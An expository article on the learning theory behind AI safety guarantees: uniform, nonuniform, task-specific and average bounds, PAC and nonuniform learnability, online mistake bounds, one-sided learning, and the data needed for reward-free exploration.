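# Uniform versus pointwise safety guarantees over families of objectives and deployments

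## What a safety guarantee covers

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement, backed by a proof or test results, that the system's behaviour will stay within some acceptable limit. Most systems do several jobs in several settings. For example, a company may train a language model once and sell it to thousands of customers, each with their own instructions, tools and users. A guarantee is *uniform* if one bound covers all of those uses, and *pointwise* if it covers each use separately, with its own bound or its own evidence. The two are easy to confuse when stated in English, but a system can have a pointwise guarantee even when a uniform one is impossible.

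An *objective* is what people ask or train a system to achieve. A *deployment* is the setting in which the system works, meaning its environment, users, inputs and permissions. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. A *loss* is a number from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible) that measures how badly an action or answer turned out. The *family* is the stated set of objectives, deployments or pairs of the two that a claim is about.

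### Two switches

Suppose a machine must press one of two switches and cannot tell whether it is in environment A or environment B. Pressing the left switch in A, or the right switch in B, kills the person standing beside that switch.

Pressing right is safe in environment A and pressing left is safe in environment B, but no policy is safe in both. If the machine presses left with probability p, the bystander survives with probability 1 − p in A and p in B. The smaller of these probabilities is never above one half, so no policy has a better worst case than tossing a fair coin, which gives the bystander a one-half chance of survival in either environment.

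The example also applies to objectives. If one customer wants the left switch and another wants the right, and the machine has no information about whose order it is filling, no policy satisfies both.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version that runs over time. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, the reward is 0 from then on. A second environment is the same with the two actions swapped. Although the family has only these two members, every learning algorithm falls behind the best policy in at least one of them, by an amount that grows in proportion to time. A single action would tell the agent which environment it is in, but if that action is the wrong one, the agent can never earn reward again.

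Every solution changes the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this kind of case "Heaven or Hell" and group the usual solutions into three types: assume that the agent can recover from any error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask someone for help. Adding a third switch that does nothing would also work.

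### The order of the words

Write e for a member of the family, π for a policy, L(π, e) for the loss that π can expect on e, and τ for the highest acceptable loss. Two claims about the switches then differ only in their word order:

- For every e there is a π with L(π, e) ≤ τ. In symbols, ∀e ∃π.
- There is a π such that, for every e, L(π, e) ≤ τ. In symbols, ∃π ∀e.

The ∀e ∃π claim allows the policy to depend on the environment, while the ∃π ∀e claim requires choosing one policy before the environment is known. The ∃π ∀e claim implies the ∀e ∃π claim, but the switches example shows that the converse is false.

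Most real claims also involve evidence. A developer applies some method to m randomly sampled examples to produce a policy. Even a good method can occasionally fail because the sample is unlucky, so the claim includes a *confidence*, written 1 − δ, which means that the method succeeds on at least that share of the samples it might have drawn. A confidence of 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular policy is safe. The claim must now also include m, and where m appears in it matters as much as where the policy appears.

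For example, an endless row of switches might contain exactly one safe switch, number n, and an engineer can test switches on a dummy before connecting the machine. Testing from the left finds the safe switch after n tests, so one method works for every row in the family. This guarantee is *nonuniform* because no number of tests fixed in advance is enough for every row. After a million tests, the safe switch could still be further along, and the machine would have to guess. If the row has only 1,000 switches, the guarantee is uniform, because 999 tests are always enough. A *task-specific* guarantee is weaker than either because it doesn't require a common method. Someone who knows that switch 40 is safe can build a machine for that row, and someone else can build a different machine for another row.

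| Guarantee | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One method, with one budget of examples, succeeds on every member | ∃ method ∃m ∀e |
| Nonuniform | One method succeeds on every member, but the data it needs depends on the member | ∃ method ∀e ∃m |
| Task-specific | Each member has its own method or its own evidence | ∀e ∃ method ∃m |
| Average | A policy fails on at most a share η of the family, with members weighted by a distribution T | P over e from T [L(π, e) > τ] ≤ η |

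A uniform guarantee implies a nonuniform one, which in turn implies a task-specific one. The nonuniform and task-specific kinds are the two forms of pointwise guarantee. The engineer with the row of switches can see when the search is over, but in practice, under a nonuniform guarantee, often nobody can. The m that is enough depends on which member of the family the developer is facing, and the developer doesn't know which one it is.

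An average guarantee applies to a weighted average over objectives or deployments, not to each one. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds such a guarantee by breaking the behaviour people want into many *requirements*, each consisting of a loss, a distribution of cases and an acceptable threshold. It evaluates a policy by the probability that it violates a randomly drawn requirement. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another its collision rate in hazardous situations. Once the car meets the imitation threshold, imitating human drivers more closely cannot make up for failing the collision requirement.

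The protection an average bound gives depends on the weights. Suppose that 99% of installations are environment A. A machine that always presses right fails on only 1% of the family, but it kills the bystander every time in B. Control engineers meet the same limit when they design from sampled data. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that a guarantee that constraints hold for most realisations cannot exclude rare violations that may be critical. An average bound does protect any single member whose weight is greater than η, since a failure there would break the bound. So for 1,000 equally weighted deployments, a failing share below 1 in 1,000 means none fails.

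### What "all" can refer to

A developer who announces that a guarantee "holds for all deployments" could mean that the same policy works for every deployment, that the same evidence budget is enough for every deployment, or that the stated confidence applies to all deployments at once. People confuse these claims, but none of them implies the others.

If an engineer can try one of the two switches on a dummy before installation, a single test is now enough in both A and B, so the budget is uniform. But the test leads to opposite policies in A and B. A uniform guarantee about a method is therefore not a guarantee about any one policy, which is what the customer receives. This difference disappears when a system learns after deployment, because the method is then the policy. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) aims for a single adaptive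 policy of this kind that does well in many environments. It attributes the difficulty, at least for families whose members can be listed, to traps like the fatal switch.

The testing budget can also vary while the policy stays the same. For example, a driving policy might handle a certain hazard correctly in two towns, where the hazard turns up on one trip in 10 in the first town and one trip in 10,000 in the second. To have a 95% chance of meeting the hazard at least once, a tester needs 29 trips in the first town and about 30,000 in the second. A flat budget of 1,000 trips per town would give the tester plenty of evidence about the first town, but less than a one in ten chance of seeing the hazard in the second.

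Confidence is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because the difference comes down to whether "for every" stands inside or outside a probability:

- For every e, P[the claim about e is right] ≥ 1 − δ.
- P[for every e, the claim about e is right] ≥ 1 − δ.

In a pointwise guarantee, the quantifier over members is outside the probability statement. Each member's claim then has its own small chance of failing because of an unlucky sample, and different samples may be unlucky for different members. Moving the quantifier inside makes the guarantee uniform, so that with high probability a single sample makes all the claims true together.

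*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) puts "for each starting state" outside the confidence statement, so the confidence applies to each state separately. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning theory term for a guarantee with both an error margin and a confidence. The system's dynamics are known, but random disturbances affect it, as gusts affect a drone, and the engineer has only a finite sample of them. The goal is a certification procedure such that, for each starting state x, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the sample, if the procedure accepts, then the system starting from x stays in the safe set for k steps with probability at least 1 − ε(x). This is enough for an operator who picked the starting state before anyone collected the sample, but not for one who picks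 a state after looking at the certificate or who will use all the states.

A system whose state changes over time has a similar problem, since the states it will pass through aren't known in advance. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses finitely many disturbance samples to prove a one-step guarantee that holds for all states simultaneously, then builds on it to get results for longer horizons.

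### What simultaneous confidence costs

For a finite family the price is surprisingly low. Suppose a tester runs a policy on n independent cases from a deployment and records a loss between 0 and 1 each time. The average of those losses estimates the true expected loss. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the chance of the estimate missing the truth by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, n is ln(40) / 0.005, which rounds up to 738 tests.

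Now suppose the tester checks 1,000 requirements on the same 738 cases. Each estimate taken alone is still right with 95% confidence, but on average as many as 50 of the 1,000 could be wrong, and the tester wouldn't know which. The standard fix is to use the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, however they depend on one another. To keep the sum at 5%, the tester allows each estimate a 0.05/1,000 chance of being wrong. The formula for N requirements becomes n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²), which gives 2,120 tests for N = 1,000.

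So a thousand times as many requirements takes less than three times as many tests. A million requirements would take 3,501. Precision is much dearer, because n grows with 1/ε²: narrowing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the cost of a single requirement from 738 tests to 18,445. And an error of five percentage points is wide for safety work. (If all 738 tests come out clean, a direct calculation does better than Hoeffding's inequality and rules out failure rates above about 0.4% at the same confidence.)

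One sample of 2,120 cases can serve 1,000 requirements only if all the requirements concern the same population of cases, such as a thousand different checks on the same customer conversations. If each requirement has its own population, each needs its own sample of 2,120, for a total of 2.12 million cases.

The union bound gives no useful guarantee for an infinite family. Dividing 5% equally among infinitely many requirements leaves each with zero, so the number of tests in the formula becomes infinite. Simultaneous confidence may still be possible, but it requires some limit on the family's complexity other than its size, such as a finite VC dimension. An average guarantee can avoid this problem because it allows mistakes about individual requirements. The certificate that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose tolerates such mistakes and doesn't use a union bound.

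The calculations so far also assume that the developer fixed the policy before drawing the tests. Suppose instead that a developer has 1,000 candidate policies, each of which fails on 10% of cases, and tests each one on 50 fresh cases. Each candidate has about a 0.5% chance of a perfect score, so around five of them should get one. If the developer ships one of those five, they will report no failures for a policy that fails on 10% of cases. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about earlier work on safety certificates for random systems, because a bound that is valid for one fixed choice does not automatically hold for a choice made by looking at the data. The developer can either use a confidence bound that holds for all the candidates simultaneously or test the selected policy again on new cases.

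### The other meaning of "pointwise"

As used above, "pointwise" describes the weaker requirement, in which the points are members of a family and each may have its own bound or budget. Some machine learning papers use the word for a stronger requirement, in which the points are single inputs and the system must behave acceptably on every one.

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, use "pointwise constraints" to mean constraints that must hold with probability one over the data, rather than only on average. To see why they want this, suppose a system serves two equally large groups of users and must keep its loss on each of two requirements to at most 0.2. Its losses on the two requirements are 0.3 and 0.05 for the first group, and 0.05 and 0.3 for the second. The average loss on each requirement is 0.175, so the system passes both on average, but it fails one requirement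 for each group.

Even so, a learner can guarantee less from a finite sample than the original constraint requires. Under Boero and colleagues' definition of learnability, the learned predictor must satisfy the constraint on at least a 1 − ε share of the data, with confidence 1 − δ.

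## Uniform and nonuniform learnability

Learning theorists have found two ways to get guarantees for infinite families when the union bound fails. Some infinite families behave like finite ones, so a uniform guarantee is still possible. For others, dividing the allowed chance of error unequally among the claims can produce a nonuniform guarantee.

Most of the theory concerns *binary classification*, sorting inputs into two groups. Suppose a company wants a filter that decides whether its AI system may answer a request. Requests arrive independently from some distribution D. People label m of them as acceptable or unacceptable, and a learning algorithm uses this sample to choose a rule from a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can choose from. The *risk* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new request from D. If some rule in the class never makes a mistake, that rule is the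 *target*.

### What the sample size may depend on

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, compare three strengths of learnability that share one inequality. Write S for the sample, A(S) for the rule that the algorithm chooses, and L_D(h) for the risk of a rule h. For every h in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(A(S)) ≤ L_D(h) + ε.

In other words, the algorithm usually does almost as well as h. The three notions differ in what a developer must know to work out how large m has to be. In the filter example, h corresponds to the objective, because it determines which requests are acceptable, and D corresponds to the deployment, because it determines which requests arrive.

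| Notion | Sample size | Across objectives | Across deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | m(ε, δ) | Uniform | Uniform |
| Nonuniform learnability | m(ε, δ, h) | Pointwise | Uniform |
| Consistency | m(ε, δ, h, D) | Pointwise | Pointwise |

Nonuniform learnability is weaker than PAC learnability only in that the sample size may depend on the objective h. Once h is fixed, a single sample size still works for every distribution of requests. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces the notion to a 1988 paper by Benedek and Itai.

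The table leaves out one combination, in which the sample size may depend on the distribution of inputs but not on the target. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) calls this "marginal-nonuniform" learning. It would suit a company that knows its traffic well but hasn't settled what to block. With two labels, however, knowing the deployment is a poor substitute for narrowing down the objective because, according to *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026), letting the sample size depend on the input distribution doesn't enlarge the set of classes that an algorithm can learn with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

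### When one sample size is enough

Suppose the filter gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above some cutoff. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, so the union bound over rules is useless. But the learning problem is easy, because the algorithm can put its cutoff anywhere between the highest score among requests that people marked acceptable and the lowest score among those they marked unacceptable.

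The number of examples needed can be calculated from two bands, one on each side of the true cutoff, each containing a share ε of all requests. If the sample includes at least one request from each band, the algorithm's cutoff lies within the bands and its risk is at most ε. A sample of m requests misses a given band with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so it misses at least one of the two with probability at most 2e^(−εm). This bound equals δ when m = ln(2/δ)/ε. For a risk of 5% and a confidence of 95%, 74 examples are enough, wherever the cutoff is and whatever the distribution of requests.

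Cutoffs are easy to learn because they are inflexible. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, and the class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cutoffs can label a single score either way, but no cutoff blocks the lower of two scores and allows the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that accept everything inside an interval have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, rules based on the sign of a sine wave have infinite VC dimension, although their only parameter is the wave's frequency.

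A finite VC dimension d lets an infinite class behave like a finite one. On m inputs, with m greater than d + 1, the class can produce at most (em/d)^d different labellings. For d = 3 and m = 1,000 that is about 740 million, while a class with no restrictions could produce 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The union bound then only has to cover the labellings, because two rules that label every input alike are interchangeable on those inputs. (The proof compares the real sample with a second, imaginary one, which keeps the number of inputs finite.)

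The central theorem of the field is that a class of binary rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples needed is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², or roughly to d/ε if the class contains a perfect rule.

An infinite VC dimension rules out PAC learning by a *no-free-lunch theorem*. For any algorithm and any sample size m, an infinite VC dimension means there are 2m requests that the class shatters. Suppose each of these requests is equally likely to arrive, and each is labelled by tossing a fair coin. The m examples reveal the labels of at most half the requests, and the algorithm can only guess the others, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all requests wrong. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average. On that labelling the algorithm's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although the class contains a rule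 that makes no mistakes.

This has the same logical form as the two switches. For each labelling, some algorithm succeeds, namely one with that labelling built in, but no single algorithm succeeds on every labelling.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every class used in practice is finite and some uniform sample size suffices for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this fact to get rough estimates of sample sizes, but for large models these are too large to be useful. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) settings. With an error of 0.05, the union bound formula then gives about 2.2 trillion labelled examples, more than anyone could collect.

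### Dividing the confidence unequally

Now suppose acceptable requests don't all lie on one side of a cutoff. The filter computes a polynomial in the score and blocks a request whenever the result is positive. A polynomial of degree n crosses zero at most n times, so the rule can switch between allowing and blocking at most n times as the score rises. With n switches, it can label n + 1 scores in every possible way but not n + 2, so the class of degree-n rules, H_n, has VC dimension n + 1. Because the degree has no limit, the class of all polynomial rules has infinite VC dimension and is therefore not PAC learnable.

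It is still nonuniformly learnable, by a method called *structural risk minimisation*. Before looking at any data, the developer gives each degree n a weight w(n), chosen so that the weights add up to at most 1. A simple choice is w(n) = 2^(−n), which gives 1/2 to degree 1, 1/4 to degree 2 and so on. Degree n then receives w(n) · δ of the total allowance for error.

Each H_n has a finite VC dimension, so with probability at least 1 − w(n)δ, the *training error* (the share of the sample that a rule mislabels) is close to the true risk for every rule in H_n at once. The shares add up to at most δ, so by the union bound all of these statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every polynomial rule h, of whatever degree n, then satisfies

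risk of h ≤ training error of h + penalty(n),

where the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

√[(VC dimension of H_n + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m].

The algorithm chooses the rule that minimizes the right-hand side of the inequality, so it chooses a more flexible rule only if that rule fits the sample better.

With m = 10,000 examples, a confidence of 95% and the constant set to 1 for illustration, the penalty for degree 1 is √[(2 + 0.69 + 3.00)/10,000], or 0.024. For degree 10 it is √[(11 + 6.93 + 3.00)/10,000], or 0.046. The algorithm therefore chooses a degree-10 rule over a single cutoff only if the degree-10 rule's training error is lower by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

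Applying the same inequality to the chosen rule and to a reference rule h of degree n shows that the chosen rule's risk exceeds h's by at most twice penalty(n). The last column below gives the sample size at which this bound falls to 0.05.

| Degree of h | Weight | Penalty at m = 10,000 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^(−1) | 0.024 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 2^(−10) | 0.046 | 33,500 |
| 100 | 2^(−100) | 0.132 | 277,300 |

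None of these numbers depends on which requests arrive, but all of them depend on h.

The learner needs some of the extra examples because it doesn't know the right degree in advance, and a different choice of weights can reduce their number. If the weights shrink like 1/n² instead of 2^(−n), the number of these extra examples grows only with the logarithm of n. Moving from the 10th class in the list to the 1,000th then multiplies that number by about 2.5.

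Sterkenburg proves that a method that chooses the rule with the lowest training error, without any penalty, cannot nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. His proof uses noisy labels that agree with a reference rule two-thirds of the time. The method fits the noise as well as the pattern, and for every large enough sample size there is a distribution on which, with probability above 1/45, its risk exceeds the reference rule's by at least 1/48.

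The weights can express almost any prior preference. For example, a developer could consider every program in a programming language and give a program that compresses to b bits the weight 2^(−b). The penalty is then √[(b + ln(2/δ))/(2m)], which is 0.20 for a program of 1,000 bytes and a sample of 100,000. The bound gives no general reason to prefer short programs, because a different language could describe the same program in three bits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses." The bound holds because the developer chose the weights before drawing the sample. Someone who sees the data first and then gives the best-fitting rule the most weight has no guarantee.

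### The limits of nonuniform learning

Polynomials are typical of what nonuniform learning can handle. A class of binary rules is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a *countable union* of classes with finite VC dimension, meaning that those classes can be arranged in a numbered list. Structural risk minimisation can learn any such union, which proves one direction. For the other, if an algorithm learns a class nonuniformly, the rules can be grouped by how many examples they need at a fixed, modest error and confidence, with one group for rules that need at most 10, another for those that need at most 11, and so on. Within each group, the same number of examples is enough for every rule, so by the no-free-lunch theorem the group's VC dimension is finite. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* reports the same result for more than two labels, with the DS dimension in place of the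 VC dimension.

So every nonuniform guarantee is a numbered list of uniform ones.

Even such a list cannot cover every rule if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Let H_1, H_2, ... be any list of classes with finite VC dimension. For each n, we can choose a finite group of inputs that is too large for H_n to shatter, with no overlap between groups. By definition, the nth group has a labelling that no rule in H_n produces. A rule that uses the missing labelling on every group belongs to none of the classes, so the list is incomplete. This is the no-free-lunch result for nonuniform learning.

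Consistency can cover every rule, at least when the set of possible inputs is countable, but it is a weak requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a learner called Memorize. It stores every labelled example, predicts the majority label for any input it has stored, and gives a fixed default label to all others. As the sample grows, unseen inputs make up a shrinking share of new data, so its risk approaches that of the best possible rule.

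But Memorize never generalises from one input to another. If a filter that works this way faces a million equally likely requests, then after 100,000 random examples it still gives the default answer to about 90% of the traffic. Reducing that share to 5% takes about 3 million examples, or about 3 billion if there are a billion possible requests. The claim that a safety filter "converges to the correct behaviour with enough data" does not, on its own, rule out a filter like this.

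### Is a nonuniform guarantee useful?

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David think nonuniform learnability is not enough for planning. Someone starting a project wants to know how many examples to collect, and only PAC learning gives that number in advance. A developer who has to learn an unknown polynomial rule may need 9,100 examples, or 277,300, or far more. For this purpose, they call PAC learning "the only useful definition of learnability." They see other uses for nonuniform learning, such as bounding the risk of the learned rule and letting developers express prior knowledge through the weights.

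Sterkenburg builds his defence on the risk bound. The penalty depends on which class the best rule belongs to, so nobody knows it before training. After training, the developer knows both the chosen rule's training error and the penalty for its class. In the example above, if the algorithm picks a degree-10 rule with a training error of 1%, the risk is at most 0.01 + 0.046, or about 5.6%, with the usual 95% confidence in the method. A company could accept the filter if its limit were 10%, but not if it were 5%.

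He also argues that the method is worth using even if the developer has little confidence in the chosen order, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. With 100 nested classes, VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, the error term is a little over half of what it would be without the division into classes if the best rule first appears in the 25th class. If the best rule first appears in the 100th, the error term is about 2% larger. A developer whose order turns out to be poor also gets some warning, since either the training error will be high or the chosen rule will come from a late class with a large penalty.

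This is a good argument for structural risk minimisation as a way of learning, but a weaker one about certification, because the developer can get a bound more simply by testing the finished rule on fresh cases. The test works whatever method produced the rule, and even Memorize could pass or fail it. Sterkenburg himself suggests that validation on separate data may be preferable where data is plentiful. The bound from training is most useful when labelled cases are too scarce to set any aside.

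Both approaches need care if the developer keeps collecting data until the result is good enough. A bound with 95% confidence at one sample size loses that confidence if someone checks it at 10,000 examples, collects more after a disappointing result and checks again. The developer can fix this by again dividing the allowed error into unequal shares. If the first check gets a 2.5% chance of error, the second 1.25% and so on, the total stays below 5% however many checks there are. But no choice of shares guarantees that the checking will end by a given date.

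### Counting mistakes over a lifetime

A deployed filter makes decisions in sequence, and its requests may come from people trying to defeat it. *Online learning* drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. At each step, an adversary supplies an input, and the algorithm predicts a label and is then told the correct one. The guarantee bounds the total number of mistakes, however long the process runs.

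This standard is much harder to meet. An adversary can always ask the cutoff filter about the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie, then declare the prediction wrong. Some of the range always remains, so the mistakes never stop, although 74 examples were enough in the PAC setting. The relevant quantity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best algorithm. It is infinite for cutoffs on a continuous scale.

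*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) gives the nonuniform version, in which the adversary must fix the target before the first input and the limit on mistakes may depend on that target. Such a limit exists exactly when the hypothesis class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. The learner lists these classes and runs the best algorithm for each in parallel. At each step, it follows the algorithm with the lowest sum of mistakes so far and position on the list.

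Suppose the target is in the kth class, whose Littlestone dimension is d. That class's algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so its score never exceeds d + k. The method therefore never follows an algorithm past position d + k, and it drops any algorithm that has made more than d + k mistakes. This limits the total number of mistakes to (d + k)². For a target in the third class, with a Littlestone dimension of 4, the limit is 49.

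The guarantee allows at most 49 mistakes in an unlimited number of decisions, but it doesn't limit when they happen. The 49th could come after ten years without any. An operator who doesn't know k and d also can't tell whether the last mistake has already happened. Lu's setting lets the algorithm continue after each mistake and gives it the correct answer, so it leaves out traps like the fatal switch, where one wrong action is too many.

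If no rule in the class is perfect, a finite total number of mistakes can't be guaranteed. Lu then bounds the *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of a reference rule. Over T steps, it grows roughly like √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class that contains the reference rule. With d = 4, this is about 2,000 extra mistakes in a million decisions.

### Rules that are valid for every remaining target

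All of the guarantees so far treat both kinds of error alike, but a safety filter that wrongly blocks a request usually does less harm than one that wrongly allows it. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which most researchers credit with introducing PAC learning, described a one-sided model. The algorithm receives only positive examples, such as actions people have approved, but it may also ask whether any particular action is acceptable. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that allows nothing unacceptable and blocks at most a share ε of the acceptable actions that come up.

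The usual guarantee in this model places "for every target" outside the probability statement, which leaves a gap that matters for safety. After training, several targets may still be consistent with everything the algorithm has received, and its rule could be valid for some of them but not others.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that an algorithm can close the gap with moderate overhead whenever the class is finite and learnable in this model. The algorithm runs as before, except that its allowed failure probability is reduced from δ to δ/N, where N is the number of possible targets. If a target h remains consistent with the examples and answers, the algorithm would have received the same information and produced the same rule had h been the true target. By the original guarantee, the probability that h remains consistent and the rule fails for it is therefore at most δ/N. Summing over all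 N targets gives a total of at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the rule is valid for every remaining target simultaneously.

The number of examples and questions needs to grow only with the logarithm of N/δ. For a million possible targets and a confidence of 95%, this multiplies the number needed by about 5.6. The resulting rule allows only what all the remaining targets allow, so the developer no longer needs to know which of them is correct. Vidyasagar had already shown that ordinary PAC learning can be strengthened in the same way.

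One-sided safety is still much harder to achieve than a low average error. In one example family, either every action is acceptable or exactly one of infinitely many is forbidden. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, and a rule that allows everything will often have a tiny risk, but no algorithm can learn the class in Valiant's model. After any finite number of approvals, the forbidden action could be any action not yet approved, so a safe rule has to block almost everything.

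Whether learning is possible can also depend on what the algorithm may ask. A *halfspace* is a rule that allows everything on one side of a flat boundary. In two or more dimensions, no algorithm can learn halfspaces in the one-sided sense from approved examples alone, but Hanneke and colleagues give a method that succeeds when it may also ask questions. If the algorithm can ask only about the corners of a cube, the task is infeasible in high dimensions because the number of questions grows too fast.

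Training only on approved examples also changes how the three notions relate. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) studies algorithms that receive only positive examples and must choose a rule from the class itself. In that setting, PAC learnability, nonuniform learnability and consistency are not equivalent even for classes of VC dimension 1, and a finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee even nonuniform learnability. A developer who trains a system only on examples of good behaviour therefore cannot rely on the standard theorems.

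### What carries over to safety claims

The most useful question to carry over is what a stated testing budget depends on. If a developer claims that a method will make a system safe for any customer's objective, a buyer can ask whether the amount of testing is the same for every objective. If it isn't, the developer should provide the numbered list of families of objectives, the budget for each family, and evidence that the order was fixed before the developer saw the test results.

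In the PAC guarantee, "for every distribution" means that the same number of examples is enough in every deployment, provided they come from that deployment. The phrase is easily misread as a guarantee that a filter trained in one deployment will work in all of them. Suppose a company trains its cutoff filter on consumer traffic, in which almost no request scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The learned cutoff could be anywhere in that gap with little effect on the filter's risk there. If a hospital then installs the filter and most of its requests score between 0.5 and 0.8, the filter could get most of them wrong. The PAC guarantee would still hold, because it ensures only that 74 examples from the hospital would have been enough to train a filter for the hospital.

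Risk is also an average over requests, so a low risk does not rule out rare disasters. If one request in 10,000 is catastrophic, a filter that allows everything has a risk of 0.01%, well within any bound discussed here, but at a million requests a day it allows about 100 catastrophic ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that developers set a separate requirement for rare disasters.

A system that doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems isn't necessarily unsafe. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns the worst labelling in a class, and real tasks may be much easier. As Sterkenburg notes, developers now get good results from extremely complex classes without any explicit penalty for complexity, which the classical theory doesn't explain. If the VC dimension is very large, this kind of argument cannot certify the system with a reasonable amount of data, so any assurance has to come from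 another source.

Finally, all three notions compare the learned rule with the best rule in the class, which may itself be unacceptable. If the best rule mislabels 3% of requests, an algorithm that comes within one percentage point of it may mislabel 4%, and more data will not bring the figure below 3%. The developer can enlarge the class in the hope of including a better rule, but learning a larger class generally takes more examples.

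## The data needed to serve every objective

The filter in the previous section learned from examples that people had labelled, so the objective shaped the data. But developers often have to collect data before anyone has settled the objective. A company might run a robot in a warehouse for months to learn how the warehouse works, then let each customer give it a different job. How much data the company needs depends on how many jobs there are and whether anyone can choose a job after looking at the data.

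### Exploring before the reward is known

Reinforcement learning researchers study this problem in a *Markov decision process*, a model of an environment with S possible states. At each step the agent takes one of A actions, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state, the action and the step number. An *episode* lasts H steps. The objective is a *reward function*, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of state, action and step. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward over an episode, and a policy is *ε-optimal* if its expected total is within ε of the best possible.

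The agent first explores for some number of episodes without any reward. Someone then reveals a reward function, and the agent must compute an ε-optimal policy from the data it already has. This is possible because the reward doesn't affect the environment's transitions, so an agent that has estimated the transition probabilities accurately enough can plan for any reward.

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In *reward-agnostic exploration*, the data must serve a limited list of reward functions that doesn't depend on the data and that the agent can't see while it explores. In *reward-free exploration*, the same data must serve every possible reward function, including any that an adversary designs after looking at the data.

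Both versions give a uniform guarantee about the amount of data, since one number of episodes is enough for every reward they cover. The agent computes a new policy for each reward, so neither version guarantees a single policy for all of them. The data must also come from the environment in which the agent will work.

Serving an adversary's reward takes more data because the adversary can choose it after seeing the data and exploit the errors. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. It reaches each state about 10 times on average, but some 6 times and others 14. If a customer decided beforehand to reward half of the states, the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching that half is typically off by about half a percentage point, because the errors for individual states mostly cancel out. If an adversary rewards only the states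 that turned up too often, the errors add up, and the estimate is about 12.5 percentage points too high. Reducing this error to half a point would take more than 600 times as many tries, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of states.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, one known reward requires H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case. Li and colleagues prove that the same number is enough for a list of rewards if ε is very small and the length of the list is at most polynomial in S, A and H. Their bound for reward-free exploration is S times larger, at H³S²A/ε².

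The proof for a list of N rewards uses the union bound, which adds a factor of about log N. This factor stays finite even for an infinite family of rewards, because the agent only needs to know roughly how much each possible next state is worth. If it rounds the worth of each of 1,000 states to one of 100 levels, there are 100^1000 possibilities, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 4,600. The set of all rewards therefore behaves like a finite list whose length has a logarithm proportional to S, which explains the second factor of S.

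*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid needing the larger amount of data. The proof extends a 2020 construction by Jin and colleagues, in which a branching path leads to many copies of an almost uniform lottery like the one above. The agent has to learn every lottery, because the reward might depend on any of them. Ridel and Cohen also let the agent wait at the start and make the lotteries change over time. A reward can then favour leaving at one particular step and reaching one particular lottery, so the agent has to learn the lotteries separately for each step. This raises the earlier lower bound by a factor of H, to H³S²A/ε², which matches the best algorithms.

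### A thousand states and a million tasks

Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 states, the robot has 10 actions, ε is 0.1 and there are a million tasks. The table ignores constants, factors of H and all logarithms except the logarithm of the number of tasks.

| What the data must serve | Growth | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One known task | SA/ε² | 1 million |
| A million tasks, exploring afresh for each | N · SA/ε² | 1 trillion |
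| A million tasks on a fixed list, exploring once | ln N · SA/ε² | 14 million |
| Every possible task | S²A/ε² | 1 billion |

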